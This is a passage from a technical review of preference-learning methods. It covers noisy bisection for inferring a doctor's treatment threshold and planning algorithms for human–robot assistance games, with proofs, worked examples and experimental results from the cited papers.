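If the prior over θ is uniform, the doctor and the machine achieve the highest expected score of any joint policy when the doctor answers every case honestly and without error and the machine bisects with α = 1. This holds for any number of rounds (Theorem 4.1 of the CIDT paper).

The proof starts from the fact that the median minimises expected distance. After honest answers, the belief is always uniform over some interval. A question that splits this interval into fractions t and 1 − t leaves an expected length of t² + (1 − t)² times the old length, which is smallest at t = ½. The same argument applies at every round, because each answer leaves the same problem on a smaller interval.

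Robertson and colleagues treat the doctor's half of the theorem briefly, saying mainly that noisier answers do worse. A counting argument shows that the doctor also can't do better by using a code in which the answers don't mean "treat" and "send home". T yes-or-no answers can form at most 2^T different sequences, and so lead to at most 2^T different estimates. Spacing these estimates evenly gives the smallest possible average distance, 1/(4 × 2^T). Bisection achieves exactly this, so the doctor has no reason to decide dishonestly.

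If the prior isn't uniform, bisection may not minimise the expected error. Suppose half of all doctors have thresholds spread evenly below 0.1 and the other half have thresholds spread evenly from 0.1 to 1. With only one question left, asking at the median, 0.1, as bisection does, leaves an expected error of 0.125, while asking at 0.5 leaves about 0.100. Bisection still finds the threshold eventually. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, instead measure success by entropy, the amount of uncertainty left in the belief. They prove that a generalised form of probabilistic bisection is optimal under that measure over the whole run of questions, even with noisy answers.

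### A doctor who is sometimes wrong

With α = 1, a single mistake permanently prevents the machine from finding θ. If the doctor with θ = 0.2 sends home the first patient, at 0.5, by mistake, the machine rules out every value below 0.5. Every later answer is then "treat", and the machine's estimate converges to 0.5.

With α = 0.75, the machine never reduces the probability of any region to zero, so later answers can undo a mistake. Suppose the doctor treats the first patient. The density becomes 1.5 below 0.5 and 0.5 above it, so the machine now gives the lower half a 75 per cent probability. The machine asks its next question at the new median, which is ⅓ because ⅓ × 1.5 = ½. If the doctor treats that patient too, the median falls to 0.22. If not, it rises to 0.44.

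Theorem 4.4, from Frazier and colleagues, covers a doctor who is right with a fixed probability above one half, however close the patient is to the threshold. The prior is again uniform. Then there is some r > 0 such that the error after n questions, multiplied by e^(rn), goes to zero with probability one, so the error eventually shrinks geometrically, as it does without noise, though more slowly. The theorem gives no value for r, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many questions it needs.

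An answer that is right 75 per cent of the time carries 0.19 bits of information, compared with one bit for an error-free answer. Gretta and Price (2023) prove in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* that the number of questions needed in problems like this is, to leading order, the number of bits required divided by the bits per answer. Six halvings require six bits, so they would take roughly 32 questions, plus some more for confidence in the result.

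A fixed error rate is a fair model of slips, such as ticking the wrong box one time in ten, but a poor model of doubt. A Boltzmann-rational doctor is almost always right with extreme patients but right only about half the time with patients near the threshold, who are the patients bisection keeps choosing. Frazier and colleagues call the fixed-probability assumption "problematic" for the same reason.

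The same large-sample calculation as for the watching program, with β known and θ = 0.1, shows how much this matters:

| Doctor | Decisions when watching | Decisions when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 369 | 6 |
| Steady (β = 100) | about 400 | about 20 |
| Erratic (β = 5) | about 12,600 | about 6,100 |

For the steady doctor, most patients are so far from the threshold that asking about them reveals almost nothing, and choosing the questions avoids those patients. The erratic doctor wavers over such a wide range that even a random patient is fairly informative, so choosing helps much less. No choice of questions reduces the number needed for the erratic doctor much below 6,100, because patients right at the threshold give the most information per answer.

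### Preferences as random thresholds

Robertson and colleagues want a method that works without knowing β or any other formula for the doctor's errors. They assume only that the doctor is more likely to treat a patient with a higher probability of a heart attack. They call such a decision rule *cumulative*, and prove that for every cumulative rule there is exactly one distribution of thresholds such that the doctor behaves as if drawing a fresh threshold from it for each patient and applying it without error. The probability of treating a patient at p is then the probability of drawing a threshold at or below p.

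Many kinds of imperfect expert fit this description. A doctor who gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time draws a threshold of 0 (treat everyone) with probability ¼, the true θ with probability ½, and a threshold above every patient (treat nobody) with probability ¼. A rota of three doctors with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 draws each a third of the time. Doctors who see only part of the chart also fit if they treat more often as the true probability rises.

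The representation is convenient, but one doctor who wavers and three doctors who disagree can produce the same distribution of answers. The machine can't tell these cases apart if it doesn't know who answered. Calling the median "the preference" needs a separate justification in each case.

The median does have the advantage that members of a group can't move it closer to their own thresholds by exaggerating. In the rota of three, the median is 0.2. The doctor at 0.4 would like it higher, but claiming a threshold of 0.9 would leave it unchanged. If the machine used the average instead, the same claim would raise the result from 0.23 to 0.4, exactly the threshold that doctor wants. Robertson and colleagues rely on this classic result about voting to argue that noisy experts and groups have no reason to misreport.

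### Voting until the answer is clear

To find the median of the random threshold, the machine has to work out whether the doctor treats patients at pₙ more or less than half the time. One answer is weak evidence, so Robertson and colleagues repeat the question with different patients of about the same probability. The machine adds 1 for each "treat" and subtracts 1 for each "send home". After m answers, it stops if the total, ignoring its sign, has reached

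√(2m × ln((m + 1)/ρ)),

where ρ is a number that the designer picks. The majority then counts as a single answer for the bisection step. Frazier and colleagues prove that this majority points the wrong way with probability at most ρ/2. The boundary rises with m because the machine checks after every answer, and repeated checking gives chance more opportunities to produce a false lead.

With ρ = 0.1, the vote needs at least ten answers even if they all agree, so a budget of 30 answers allows at most three bisection steps. If the doctor is right 60 per cent of the time at that probability, a vote typically takes around 420 answers, and at 51 per cent it takes around 67,000. If the question falls exactly on the threshold, the vote will probably never end. Frazier and colleagues point out that this isn't entirely bad, since the machine has found the threshold, but it has no way to detect this.

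Theorem 4.5 gives the resulting speed. It requires the doctor's accuracy to grow with distance from the threshold, at least as fast as

accuracy at p ≥ ½ + A × |p − θ|^k,

for some positive constants A and k. The machine's estimate is then a weighted average of all the probabilities it asked about, with more weight where the vote took longer, since a long vote is a sign that the threshold is near. After T answers in total, the error is at most of order T^(−δ), where δ can be any number below 1/(2k). (The printed theorem claims slightly more than this, but the proof shows only that the error multiplied by T^δ stays bounded.)

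For a Boltzmann-rational doctor, k = 1, a case that Frazier and colleagues had already covered. Halving the error then takes a little over four times as many answers, compared with a little over 16 times as many when k = 2. *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Ramdas and Singh, 2015) gives the best possible rate as T^(−1/(2k)), up to logarithmic factors, so there isn't much room for improvement. It also gives an algorithm that reaches this rate without being given k. The algorithm spreads its questions evenly over a range, computes a best estimate, halves the range around that estimate, and repeats. In the CIDT version, the designer needs at least an upper limit on k to choose δ.

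### When the experts fall into two camps

The accuracy condition is an assumption about people, and it can fail even when the random threshold has *full support*, meaning that every interval between 0 and 1 has some chance of containing the threshold. Robertson and colleagues mistakenly claim in an appendix that full support guarantees the condition.

Suppose the share of doctors in a large panel with thresholds at or below p is ½ + 4(p − ½)³. Every interval contains some thresholds, so the support is full, and the median is 0.5, but very few thresholds are close to it. The panel treats a patient at 0.6 only 50.4 per cent of the time, and the margin above 50 per cent grows with the cube of the distance from the median. The proof in the appendix works only if this margin grows at least in proportion to the distance, which it doesn't near the median. The theorem can still apply with k = 3,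 but halving the error then takes more than 64 times as many answers.

In a worse case, the share is ½ plus 3.69 × exp(−1/|p − ½|) above the median and ½ minus the same amount below it. The support is still full, but the curve is so flat at the median that no value of k works, and the theorem therefore guarantees nothing.

The condition holds if the density of thresholds stays above some positive number throughout some interval around the median. If the density there is at least A, the share of doctors who treat rises by at least A × d over a distance d, which is the condition with k = 1. Full support isn't necessary, since the doctor who errs a quarter of the time uses only three thresholds and satisfies the condition easily.

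The failure is most likely in a group with two camps and hardly anyone between them, such as cautious doctors near 0.1 and sparing ones near 0.4. If the camps are equally large, the median lies in the gap, and every patient in the gap splits the panel about evenly. Robertson and colleagues mention in their limitations that their experiments suggest trouble where the distribution has little support.

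Gretta and Price set an easier goal, which is to find any point where the probability of "treat" is within some margin of one half. For a panel with two camps, any point in the gap between them qualifies. Their bound is finite and doesn't depend on the density. On a grid of 100 possible thresholds, finding a point where the panel treats between 40 and 60 per cent of patients takes about 230 answers to leading order. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) applies this result to finding the median of any random quantity by asking whether it is below a given value, which is the same task as finding the median doctor.

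The drawback is that similar votes don't guarantee similar thresholds. For the erratic doctor with β = 5, a treatment rate between 40 and 60 per cent determines θ only to within about eight percentage points.

### Deciding and teaching can still come apart

These methods find the median of what the doctor does, which may differ from what the doctor thinks is right. Suppose a doctor thinks the right threshold is 0.10 but, on a busy ward, treats half of the patients at 0.15 and fewer below that. A machine that estimates the median will settle on 0.15. To teach it 0.10, the doctor would have to answer "treat" for patients between 0.10 and 0.15 whom they would usually send home.

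Robertson and colleagues call this difference between classifying and demonstrating the *description–experience gap*, and measure it by the size of the set of cases where the two conflict. In the general setting, they assume that the doctor makes the correction. This is a strong assumption, because the doctor must know their own bias and know that the machine looks for a median. A doctor who knew both might do better to state a number. Robertson and colleagues would prefer the gap to be small, so that people don't have to think about how the machine works while they answer. They drop the assumption for rational experts, noisy experts and groups, but voting doesn't remove a consistent bias, because it isn't random noise.

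### Tests with simulated doctors

All the experiments in the CIDT paper use simulated experts. In the synthetic experiments, Robertson and colleagues generated 10,000 cases and let the machine ask about 30. To ask about a given probability, it picked at random from the 20 closest cases. They tried an expert who gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, a group that draws a new threshold for each question, and an expert who weighs the evidence slightly wrongly. For all three, CIDT approached the right threshold faster than passive inverse decision theory (IDT). By asking for quantiles besides the median, with 30 answers for each, it could also trace most of the curve that relates a patient's probability to the chance of treatment.

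The groups were rather easy ones. With the settings in the appendix, each group's average threshold falls between about 0.17 and 0.5, most individual thresholds lie within a few points of that average, and no group was split into two camps.

A further experiment used a real dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each. The simulated expert used a random subset of the measurements, and the researchers compared the threshold that each method found with the one that IDT found from the whole training set. These are the average errors over 30 runs:

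| Cases decided | Measurements used | Error with IDT | Error with CIDT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0.176 | 0.063 | 64% |
| 15 | 25 | 0.171 | 0.061 | 64% |
| 15 | 30 | 0.194 | 0.048 | 75% |
| 30 | 15 | 0.174 | 0.046 | 74% |
| 30 | 25 | 0.157 | 0.061 | 61% |
| 30 | 30 | 0.195 | 0.047 | 76% |

Choosing the cases reduced the error by well over half every time. But the errors are far larger than the theory predicts under ideal conditions, where 15 questions would locate the threshold to within 0.00002. Doubling the number of questions also made almost no difference to CIDT when the expert used 25 or 30 measurements, although with geometric convergence the error should have fallen sharply. A likely reason is that the dataset is small and most of its tumours are clearly benign or malignant, so the machine soon runs out of cases near the probability it needs. An error of 0.05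 is also quite large for a doctor whose threshold is 0.1.

Robertson and colleagues say their main limitation is that they didn't test with human subjects. They also have no optimal algorithm for the general setting, haven't tried to solve the game with reinforcement learning, and don't fully analyze how to choose the weighting exponent δ.

### Tests with people

Nobody appears to have tested CIDT on practising doctors since then. The nearest evidence comes from *performance metric elicitation*, which asks people to compare classifiers instead of deciding single cases. Each question shows a table for each of two classifiers, counting the patients it gets right and wrong in each direction, and the person picks the better classifier. For a broad class of scoring rules, the best classifier is a threshold on probability, so finding a person's scoring rule again means finding one number.

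Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try this with people. They showed pairs of breast cancer classifiers to ten subjects. In each round, the program chose five thresholds spaced evenly over the current range, and the subject compared each neighbouring pair. Since a person's approval should rise up to their preferred threshold and fall after it, four comparisons are enough to halve the range. Five rounds, or 20 comparisons, narrowed the range to a width below 0.05.

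The thresholds ran from 0.031 to 0.359, so one subject treated a missed cancer as about 31 times as bad as a false alarm and another as less than twice as bad. The program then asked 15 more questions about random pairs, and its predictions matched the subjects' answers 91 per cent of the time on average, with a low of 73 per cent. Ali and colleagues admit that they can't say how good this is without a baseline. Many random pairs probably have an obvious winner. The subjects were 25 to 28 years old, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare.

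The interviews may be more informative than the scores. Every subject could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, and they found comparing classifiers easier than putting a number on the difference. This supports the basic idea of inferring θ from choices. Robertson and colleagues believe people find single cases easier than tables, but the study didn't test this because subjects didn't decide any single cases.

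Later work has mostly extended the questions to more than one trade-off. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, consider money and delay alongside a classifier's accuracy, but test the method only on synthetic data. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) is meant for clinicians, who compare pairs of treatment outcomes drawn from real patients to keep the questions clinically realistic. It picks questions to make treatment decisions accurate for a particular group of patients, so its score is closer to what matters in practice than CIDT's distance. Tests so far use controlled experiments and partly simulated data on Parkinson's disease. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) includes a study with human users and a case study on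 radiotherapy for cervical cancer. Its simulated users adjust their limits by fixed rules, but according to the paper, real decision-makers are more flexible and explore more as they gain confidence.

The most complete test with people is about heart transplants. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities to compare pairs of results for a whole transplant system. Each result had six parts, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients. A person's preferences are therefore six weights instead of one threshold, and each answer cuts the space of possible weights with a plane. The program chooses questions whose planes pass near the centre of the remaining space, much as bisection splits at the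 median.

This works well in practice but has no proven limit on the number of questions, so after 30 questions the program switches to a slower procedure that has one. The slower procedure keeps a list of candidate weightings, uses the person's answers to rank a random sample, and removes every candidate that the ranking shows can't be best. For d weights and an error of ε, the expected number of questions grows roughly as d² × log²(1/ε). Any method needs at least d × log(1/ε) questions, up to a constant factor. Both results assume that people answer without error. If the program can't assume that the parts add up, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of parts.

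People needed 39.8 questions on average to reach the program's target of ε = 0.05, with a range from 17 to 74. Zilberstein and colleagues then asked each person ten more random questions, and the learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers. When they allowed disagreements over pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.1, the figure was 91.2 per cent, so most of the misses were close calls. This agreement is weak evidence about whether the weights are within 0.05 of the truth, because the guarantee assumes people answer without errors. The number of questions was also a burden, since the people who dropped out did so after 8.3 questions on average.

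## How is the best joint plan computed when decisions come in sequence?

When two players act over many steps, there are soon too many possible joint policies for any computer to search. Assistance games are easier than most such problems because the human's only private information is θ, which never changes. Algorithms that take advantage of this can solve small games exactly in under a second and find good approximate solutions to somewhat larger ones. But a game can have several equally good joint policies, and a real person may not follow the one the algorithm finds.

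### Why two players are harder than one

Suppose two players cooperate for five steps. At each step, each player chooses between two actions, and between steps each privately sees one of two signals. A policy specifies an action for every sequence of signals the player might have seen, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such sequences. Each player therefore has 2^31 possible policies, about two billion, and there are nearly 5 × 10^18 pairs. With ten steps, one player alone has about 10^308 policies. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, because it is exponential in the number of signal sequences, which itself grows exponentially with the number of steps.

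A single decision-maker in a POMDP has just as many policies, but can replace its history with a belief about the hidden state. Two players with separate information can't do this so easily. The first needs a belief about what the second has seen, the second needs a belief about what the first believes, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) call this an infinite hierarchy in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. The general problem, a *decentralised POMDP* or Dec-POMDP, is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that general-purpose algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

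An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP in which both players see every state and every action. Only θ is private, and the human learns it before the first step.

### A coordinator who sees what both players see

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a method from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed it in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) for any group of controllers that share some of their information. The method introduces a fictitious coordinator who sees exactly the information that all the controllers share. In an assistance game, the coordinator sees the states and actions but not θ.

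At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a *decision rule* δ, which lists an action for every possible θ. The human gets a rule because the right action depends on θ, and then takes the action listed for the actual θ. In the kitchen game, where the human wants either soup or a sandwich, the instruction might be "robot, prepare meat; human, prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich".

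The coordinator is a single decision-maker whose only unknown is θ, and it learns about θ from the human's actions. The game is therefore an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ), with |S| × |Θ| possible values. A kitchen that holds zero, one or two units of each of three ingredients has 27 states, so with two recipes the POMDP has 54.

The two players and the coordinator can carry out the same plans. Under any joint policy, the robot's action depends only on h, the history that both players have seen, so the coordinator can work it out. The coordinator can copy the human's policy by setting δ(θ) to whatever a human with that θ would do after h. Conversely, the players can follow any coordinator's policy without a coordinator, because each can calculate what the coordinator would choose after h. That choice includes a rule for the human, but the robot can compute the whole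 choice and carry out its own half, as in the fuller proof in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021). A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this step was wrong or unclear because of the rule for the human.

The method depends on θ being the only private information. If the doctor could examine the patient while the program alone saw the laboratory results, each would build up a private history, and the coordinator's hidden state would have to include both. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies such games and points out that finding the best pair is again NEXP-hard. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) makes some progress on the general problem by having the planner choose the players' rules one at a time, which reduces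 the worst-case complexity of a single planning update from doubly exponential to polynomial.

### Why the belief is enough

The robot doesn't need to remember the history if it keeps track of the current state and its belief. The CIDT machine relied on this result when it chose each question based only on its belief. The result is fairly easy to derive using the coordinator.

If two histories end in the same state s with the same belief b, any plan the coordinator follows from there has the same expected reward after both. For any given θ, the plan leads to the same probabilities of future states, actions and rewards, because T and r depend only on the state, the actions and θ. Each θ also has the same probability after both histories, because b is the same. A plan that is best after one history is therefore also best after the other, so the coordinator can choose from s and b alone. The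 robot also needs only s and b, since it just carries out its half of the coordinator's choice, while the human needs θ as well.

With a human who follows the rule exactly, the belief update is very simple. After the human takes action a_H,

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) if δ(θ) = a_H, and 0 otherwise.

The robot rules out every θ for which δ prescribes a different action from the one it observes, so what it learns from an action depends on δ. If δ is "tomatoes for soup, bread for a sandwich", the robot can conclude that a human who picks bread wants a sandwich. It learns nothing from the same choice if δ is "bread for either".

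### Too many rules to choose from

At each step, the coordinator can choose any of |A_H|^|Θ| decision rules and combine it with any of the robot's |A_R| actions. In the kitchen, each player can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing, so with two recipes there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations. (Hadfield-Menell prints 32, which seems to be an error.) With five actions each and ten possible values of θ, there are 5^10 × 5 = 48,828,125 combinations. With twenty values of θ, there are almost 5 × 10^14.

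Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Their algorithm starts from the robot's side, with a *conditional plan* σ = (a_R, v). Here a_R is the robot's action now, and v(a_H) is the plan it will follow next if the human takes action a_H. A human who knows both θ and σ faces no uncertainty about how the robot will respond, so the best reply is an ordinary calculation:

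1. Start at the last step and work backwards, so that the value α of every shorter plan is already available for each state and each θ.
2. For a longer plan σ, calculate the value of each human action for each θ:

Q(s, a_H; θ, σ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × α_v(a_H)(s′, θ), where the sum is over next states s′.

3. For each θ separately, keep the best action's value: α_σ(s, θ) = max Q(s, a_H; θ, σ) over a_H.
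4. Discard plans that aren't best for any belief, and go back one step.
5. At the start of the game, pick the plan with the highest average value, Σ b(θ) × α_σ(s, θ).

Step 3 is the modified part of the *Bellman update*, the standard formula for calculating a decision's value from the values of what can follow it.

To see it at work, give the kitchen two time steps, and let each player prepare one ingredient or do nothing in each step. Soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes, and a sandwich takes one meat and two bread. Consider a plan in which the robot prepares meat first and then copies the human if the human's first ingredient was bread or tomatoes. Otherwise, the robot does nothing in the second step. If we ignore discounting, these are the values of the human's possible first actions:

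| Human's first action | Human wants soup | Human wants a sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Tomatoes | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, the robot adds a second portion, the human adds bread, and the soup is complete. Someone cooking alone could also start with bread, but here the robot would respond with a second slice, which is one too many. The human therefore starts with tomatoes, and the robot can infer from this which meal to make. The algorithm found the rule "tomatoes for soup, bread for a sandwich" by comparing eight numbers instead of checking all 16 possible rules.

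The proof that this always works uses the same separation. For a fixed plan σ, the expected value of a rule δ is Σ b(θ) × Q(s, δ(θ); θ, σ). Changing the rule's action for soup affects only the soup term, so the best rule consists of the best action for each θ. With five actions and ten values of θ, finding it takes 50 comparisons instead of almost ten million. Every rule that the algorithm skips does no better against the same plan, so the best plan, together with the human's reply to it, is an optimal joint policy. Malik and colleagues show that the time and memory for each step of planning fall by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. In the large example, the planner considers only the robot's five actions instead of 48,828,125 combinations.

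The number of plans can still grow very quickly. If the human and the robot each have four actions, the robot has 4 one-step plans, 4 × 4^4 = 1,024 two-step plans, and more than four trillion three-step plans before the algorithm discards any. As Fisac and colleagues point out, POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that solves all of them.

### Allowing for human error

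The update can also handle a human who makes mistakes, provided that the probability of each action depends only on the Q-values, in a way the robot knows. The average then replaces the maximum in step 3:

α_σ(s, θ) = Σ P(a_H | Q) × Q(s, a_H; θ, σ), with the sum running over the human's actions.

The Boltzmann-rational model fits this description. If we ignore errors in the second step, a human who wants soup in the two-step kitchen begins with tomatoes 98 per cent of the time when β = 5, but only 48 per cent of the time when β = 1.

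Malik and colleagues prove optimality only for a rational human, and the proof doesn't fully carry over to one who makes mistakes. Suppose the better of two human actions is worth 1 and the worse is worth 0. With β = 5, the average value is 0.993. If the robot's plan raises the value of the worse action to 0.5, the human picks it more often, and the average falls to 0.962. A plan that responds badly to mistakes can therefore score higher because it makes them rarer, and step 4 might already have discarded parts of such a plan. The resulting policy is still sensible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is the best one.

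### How far the algorithms scale

Malik and colleagues tested the update in kitchens of different sizes, where the reward was 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise, and the robot initially considered all recipes equally likely. With two ingredients, exact planning took this long:

| Recipes | Coordinator's choices per step | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
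| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

On a computer with 16 GB of memory, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster with three recipes. Adding a third ingredient slowed both methods more than adding recipes did, because it also gives the robot another action. With three ingredients, the standard update did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

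For bigger kitchens, they adapted two approximate methods. One, *point-based value iteration*, calculates the best plan only for a sample of beliefs. In one hour, the standard and modified versions both reached the maximum score of 0.9025 with three or four ingredients. With five ingredients, the standard version scored 0, while the modified version reached the maximum with five, six and seven. With four recipes, the standard version scored 0.45 and the modified version scored 0.68.

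The point-based method has only a weak guarantee. Its error is at most (R_max − R_min) × ε_B / (1 − γ)², where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards and ε_B is the largest distance between any belief that could arise and the nearest one in the sample. If γ is 0.95, rewards are between 0 and 1, and ε_B is 0.01, the error is guaranteed only to be at most 4, even though no score on the task can exceed 1. The good results in the kitchen are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

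The other method, *POMCP*, estimates the value of actions by simulating many random continuations of the game. The adapted version keeps running estimates of the human's Q-values for each θ and uses these to simulate the human's choices. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, it averaged 0.63, compared with 0.43 for standard POMCP and 0.51 for FV-POMCP, a variant for teams. The scores varied a lot (±0.22 for the adapted version). With six or seven ingredients and two recipes, the adapted version was the only one of the three to solve the game within 30,000 simulations. One of the solved games had about 10^10 states. The theorem for this method guarantees that it converges to the optimal value as the number of simulations goes to infinity, but doesn't give a number of simulations that is enough for a particular game.

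Another test used a game in which a scientist and a Mars rover take turns steering the rover around a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks. Only the scientist knows what each rock is worth. The other two methods ran out of memory once the rover could take more than one step per turn. The adapted method found the optimal policy in under two hours when each player had two steps per turn.

According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), these are still toy problems, and planning over beliefs remains too slow for a robot to do while working with someone. The paper avoids this difficulty for a special class of games in which one round of best responses is enough. *AssistanceZero* instead uses neural networks, which can handle far more possible goals but have no proof of optimality.

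### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots

A year before Malik and colleagues, Fisac and colleagues included human error in the game, drawing on research into how people teach each other. Their human is *pedagogic*, meaning that the human's actions teach the robot, but only as far as this improves the result. Their robot is *pragmatic*, meaning that it interprets the human's actions as partly meant to inform.

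In their version, the human sees the robot's action before choosing, because people can often tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving. Two equations describe the human's choice and the robot's interpretation:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

new b(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × old b(θ)

The human's choice rule and the robot's interpretation of it depend on each other. The human's choice depends on Q, which includes the value of the robot's next action. That action depends on the robot's new belief, which depends on how likely the human was to make that choice under each θ. A solution is a *fixed point*, a choice rule and an interpretation that are each correct given the other. The algorithm finds one for every step, working backwards from the end of the game, where there is no next robot action to consider. The robot picks the action with the highest expected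 Q under its belief. Malik and colleagues don't need to search for fixed points, because they fix the robot's whole plan before they work out the human's reply.

Fisac and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium with another kitchen example. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, toast and chopped spinach. Only the robot can purée or toast, so it has to find out which meal the human wants. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the human wants salad. On the second turn, the human waits.

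A robot that uses standard IRL interprets this as the behaviour of someone who assumes the robot already knows the recipe. Such a person might wait even if they wanted salad, presumably because the robot could add the spinach, so the robot continues to believe the human wants salad and the meal fails. The pragmatic robot sees the same behaviour but reasons that a human who wanted salad would have added spinach to confirm it. It concludes that the human wants soup and purées the tomatoes.

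With four recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which is right, these were the success rates:

| Simulated human | Standard IRL | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human is so erratic that neither approach does much better than picking a recipe at random. At β = 5, the pedagogic pair outperforms even standard IRL with a perfectly rational human. Fisac and colleagues tested the approaches only with a simulated human, who always reasoned exactly as the robot expected.

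### Several best plans, and nobody to choose between them

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing an optimal pair doesn't by itself solve the game. If there are several optimal pairs and the players haven't agreed on one beforehand, each may have a different one in mind. They leave this coordination problem to future work.

In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the button that matches the object works perfectly if the robot expects that, but so does pressing the opposite button if the robot expects that instead. If the human and the robot follow different conventions, the robot brings the wrong object every time, which is worse than guessing. With ten buttons and ten objects, there are 3,628,800 conventions that work equally well. People tend to settle on the obvious one, which economists call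 a *focal point*, but a solver that only compares expected rewards can't identify it.

The two-step kitchen has the same problem, even though its actions also do useful work. In one optimal pair, the human prepares bread to signal a sandwich and tomatoes to signal soup. In another, the human starts with bread for soup and does nothing for a sandwich. Both players then add tomatoes if the human started with bread, and add bread otherwise. Both pairs always produce the right meal in two steps. But if a human following the first convention prepares bread for a sandwich, a robot following the second will add a tomato.

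In another, much safer plan, the robot always prepares meat and then bread, whatever the human does. The human can complete either meal by adding the rest, and the robot doesn't need to learn anything. This plan gets the same score as the other two, so the algorithm doesn't favour it. Malik and colleagues report yet another solution for these recipes, in which the human prepares tomatoes for soup and waits for a sandwich. They say that waiting signals a sandwich, since preparing any ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. But given the right plan, bread is just as clear a signal. Emmons and colleagues suggest that when several pairs are optimal, those that require simpler behaviour from the human may be more plausible.

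Players can also get stuck on a pair that isn't optimal, like the doctor who answers carelessly and the program that ignores the answers. In an example from Hadfield-Menell, a human demonstrates a task on a map without lava, and the robot then decides whether to work on a map with lava. Two routes are equally good for the demonstration, so the human could signal whether lava is desirable by choosing between them. If the human chooses at random and the robot ignores the choice, the signal goes unused. If they do use it, either route could mean "lava is good", and a robot that assumes the wrong one will do the opposite of what the human wants.

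In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, Malik and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the human follows the plan. These are the success rates with a rational human and a robot that expects one:

| | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects standard IRL behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Human teaches | 100% | 100% |
| Human doesn't teach | 74% | 70% |

In this kitchen, nearly all the benefit came from the human's half of the plan. Whether the robot expected teaching made no difference when the human taught, and expecting it added only four points when the human didn't. The robot's interpretation can be decisive in other games, as the soup-and-salad episode shows.

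Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, mostly men with a technical background, who cooked with two virtual robots. One used the assistance-game solution and the other standard IRL. Each person tried two, three, four and five recipes once with each robot, and every meal had to be ready in two steps. Overall, the assistance-game robot did only slightly better (p = 0.08). It had a clear advantage with five recipes, based on just 12 attempts per robot, and none with fewer. Ten of the 12 people preferred the assistance-game robot.

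Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one described picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that people teach without much prompting, at least in a task this short. But the researchers had told the participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that didn't, so the participants didn't have to work out how each robot would interpret their choices.

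## When is a simple procedure provably good enough?

A machine can sometimes help almost as well as possible without planning over beliefs. If a person can ignore bad suggestions without any loss, a machine that always makes the suggestion the person is most likely to accept will make few bad ones, even when there are a million possible goals. If the person's next action can reveal the goal without slowing the task, one round of reasoning about how the person would signal gives an optimal joint policy. Both proofs assume the person makes no mistakes.

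### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

Several years before the first paper on assistance games, Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, studied a simpler model in which a person and a machine take turns and only the person knows the goal. The goal might be a dish to cook or a folder to open. The person never tries to teach the machine the goal, so the machine's problem is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden.

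Fern and Tadepalli prove that finding the best policy for helping a person with a hidden goal is, in the worst case, as hard as solving a general POMDP, even though the goal never changes and the person's actions can reveal it. The problem is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a predictable effect, a restriction that makes general POMDPs somewhat easier.

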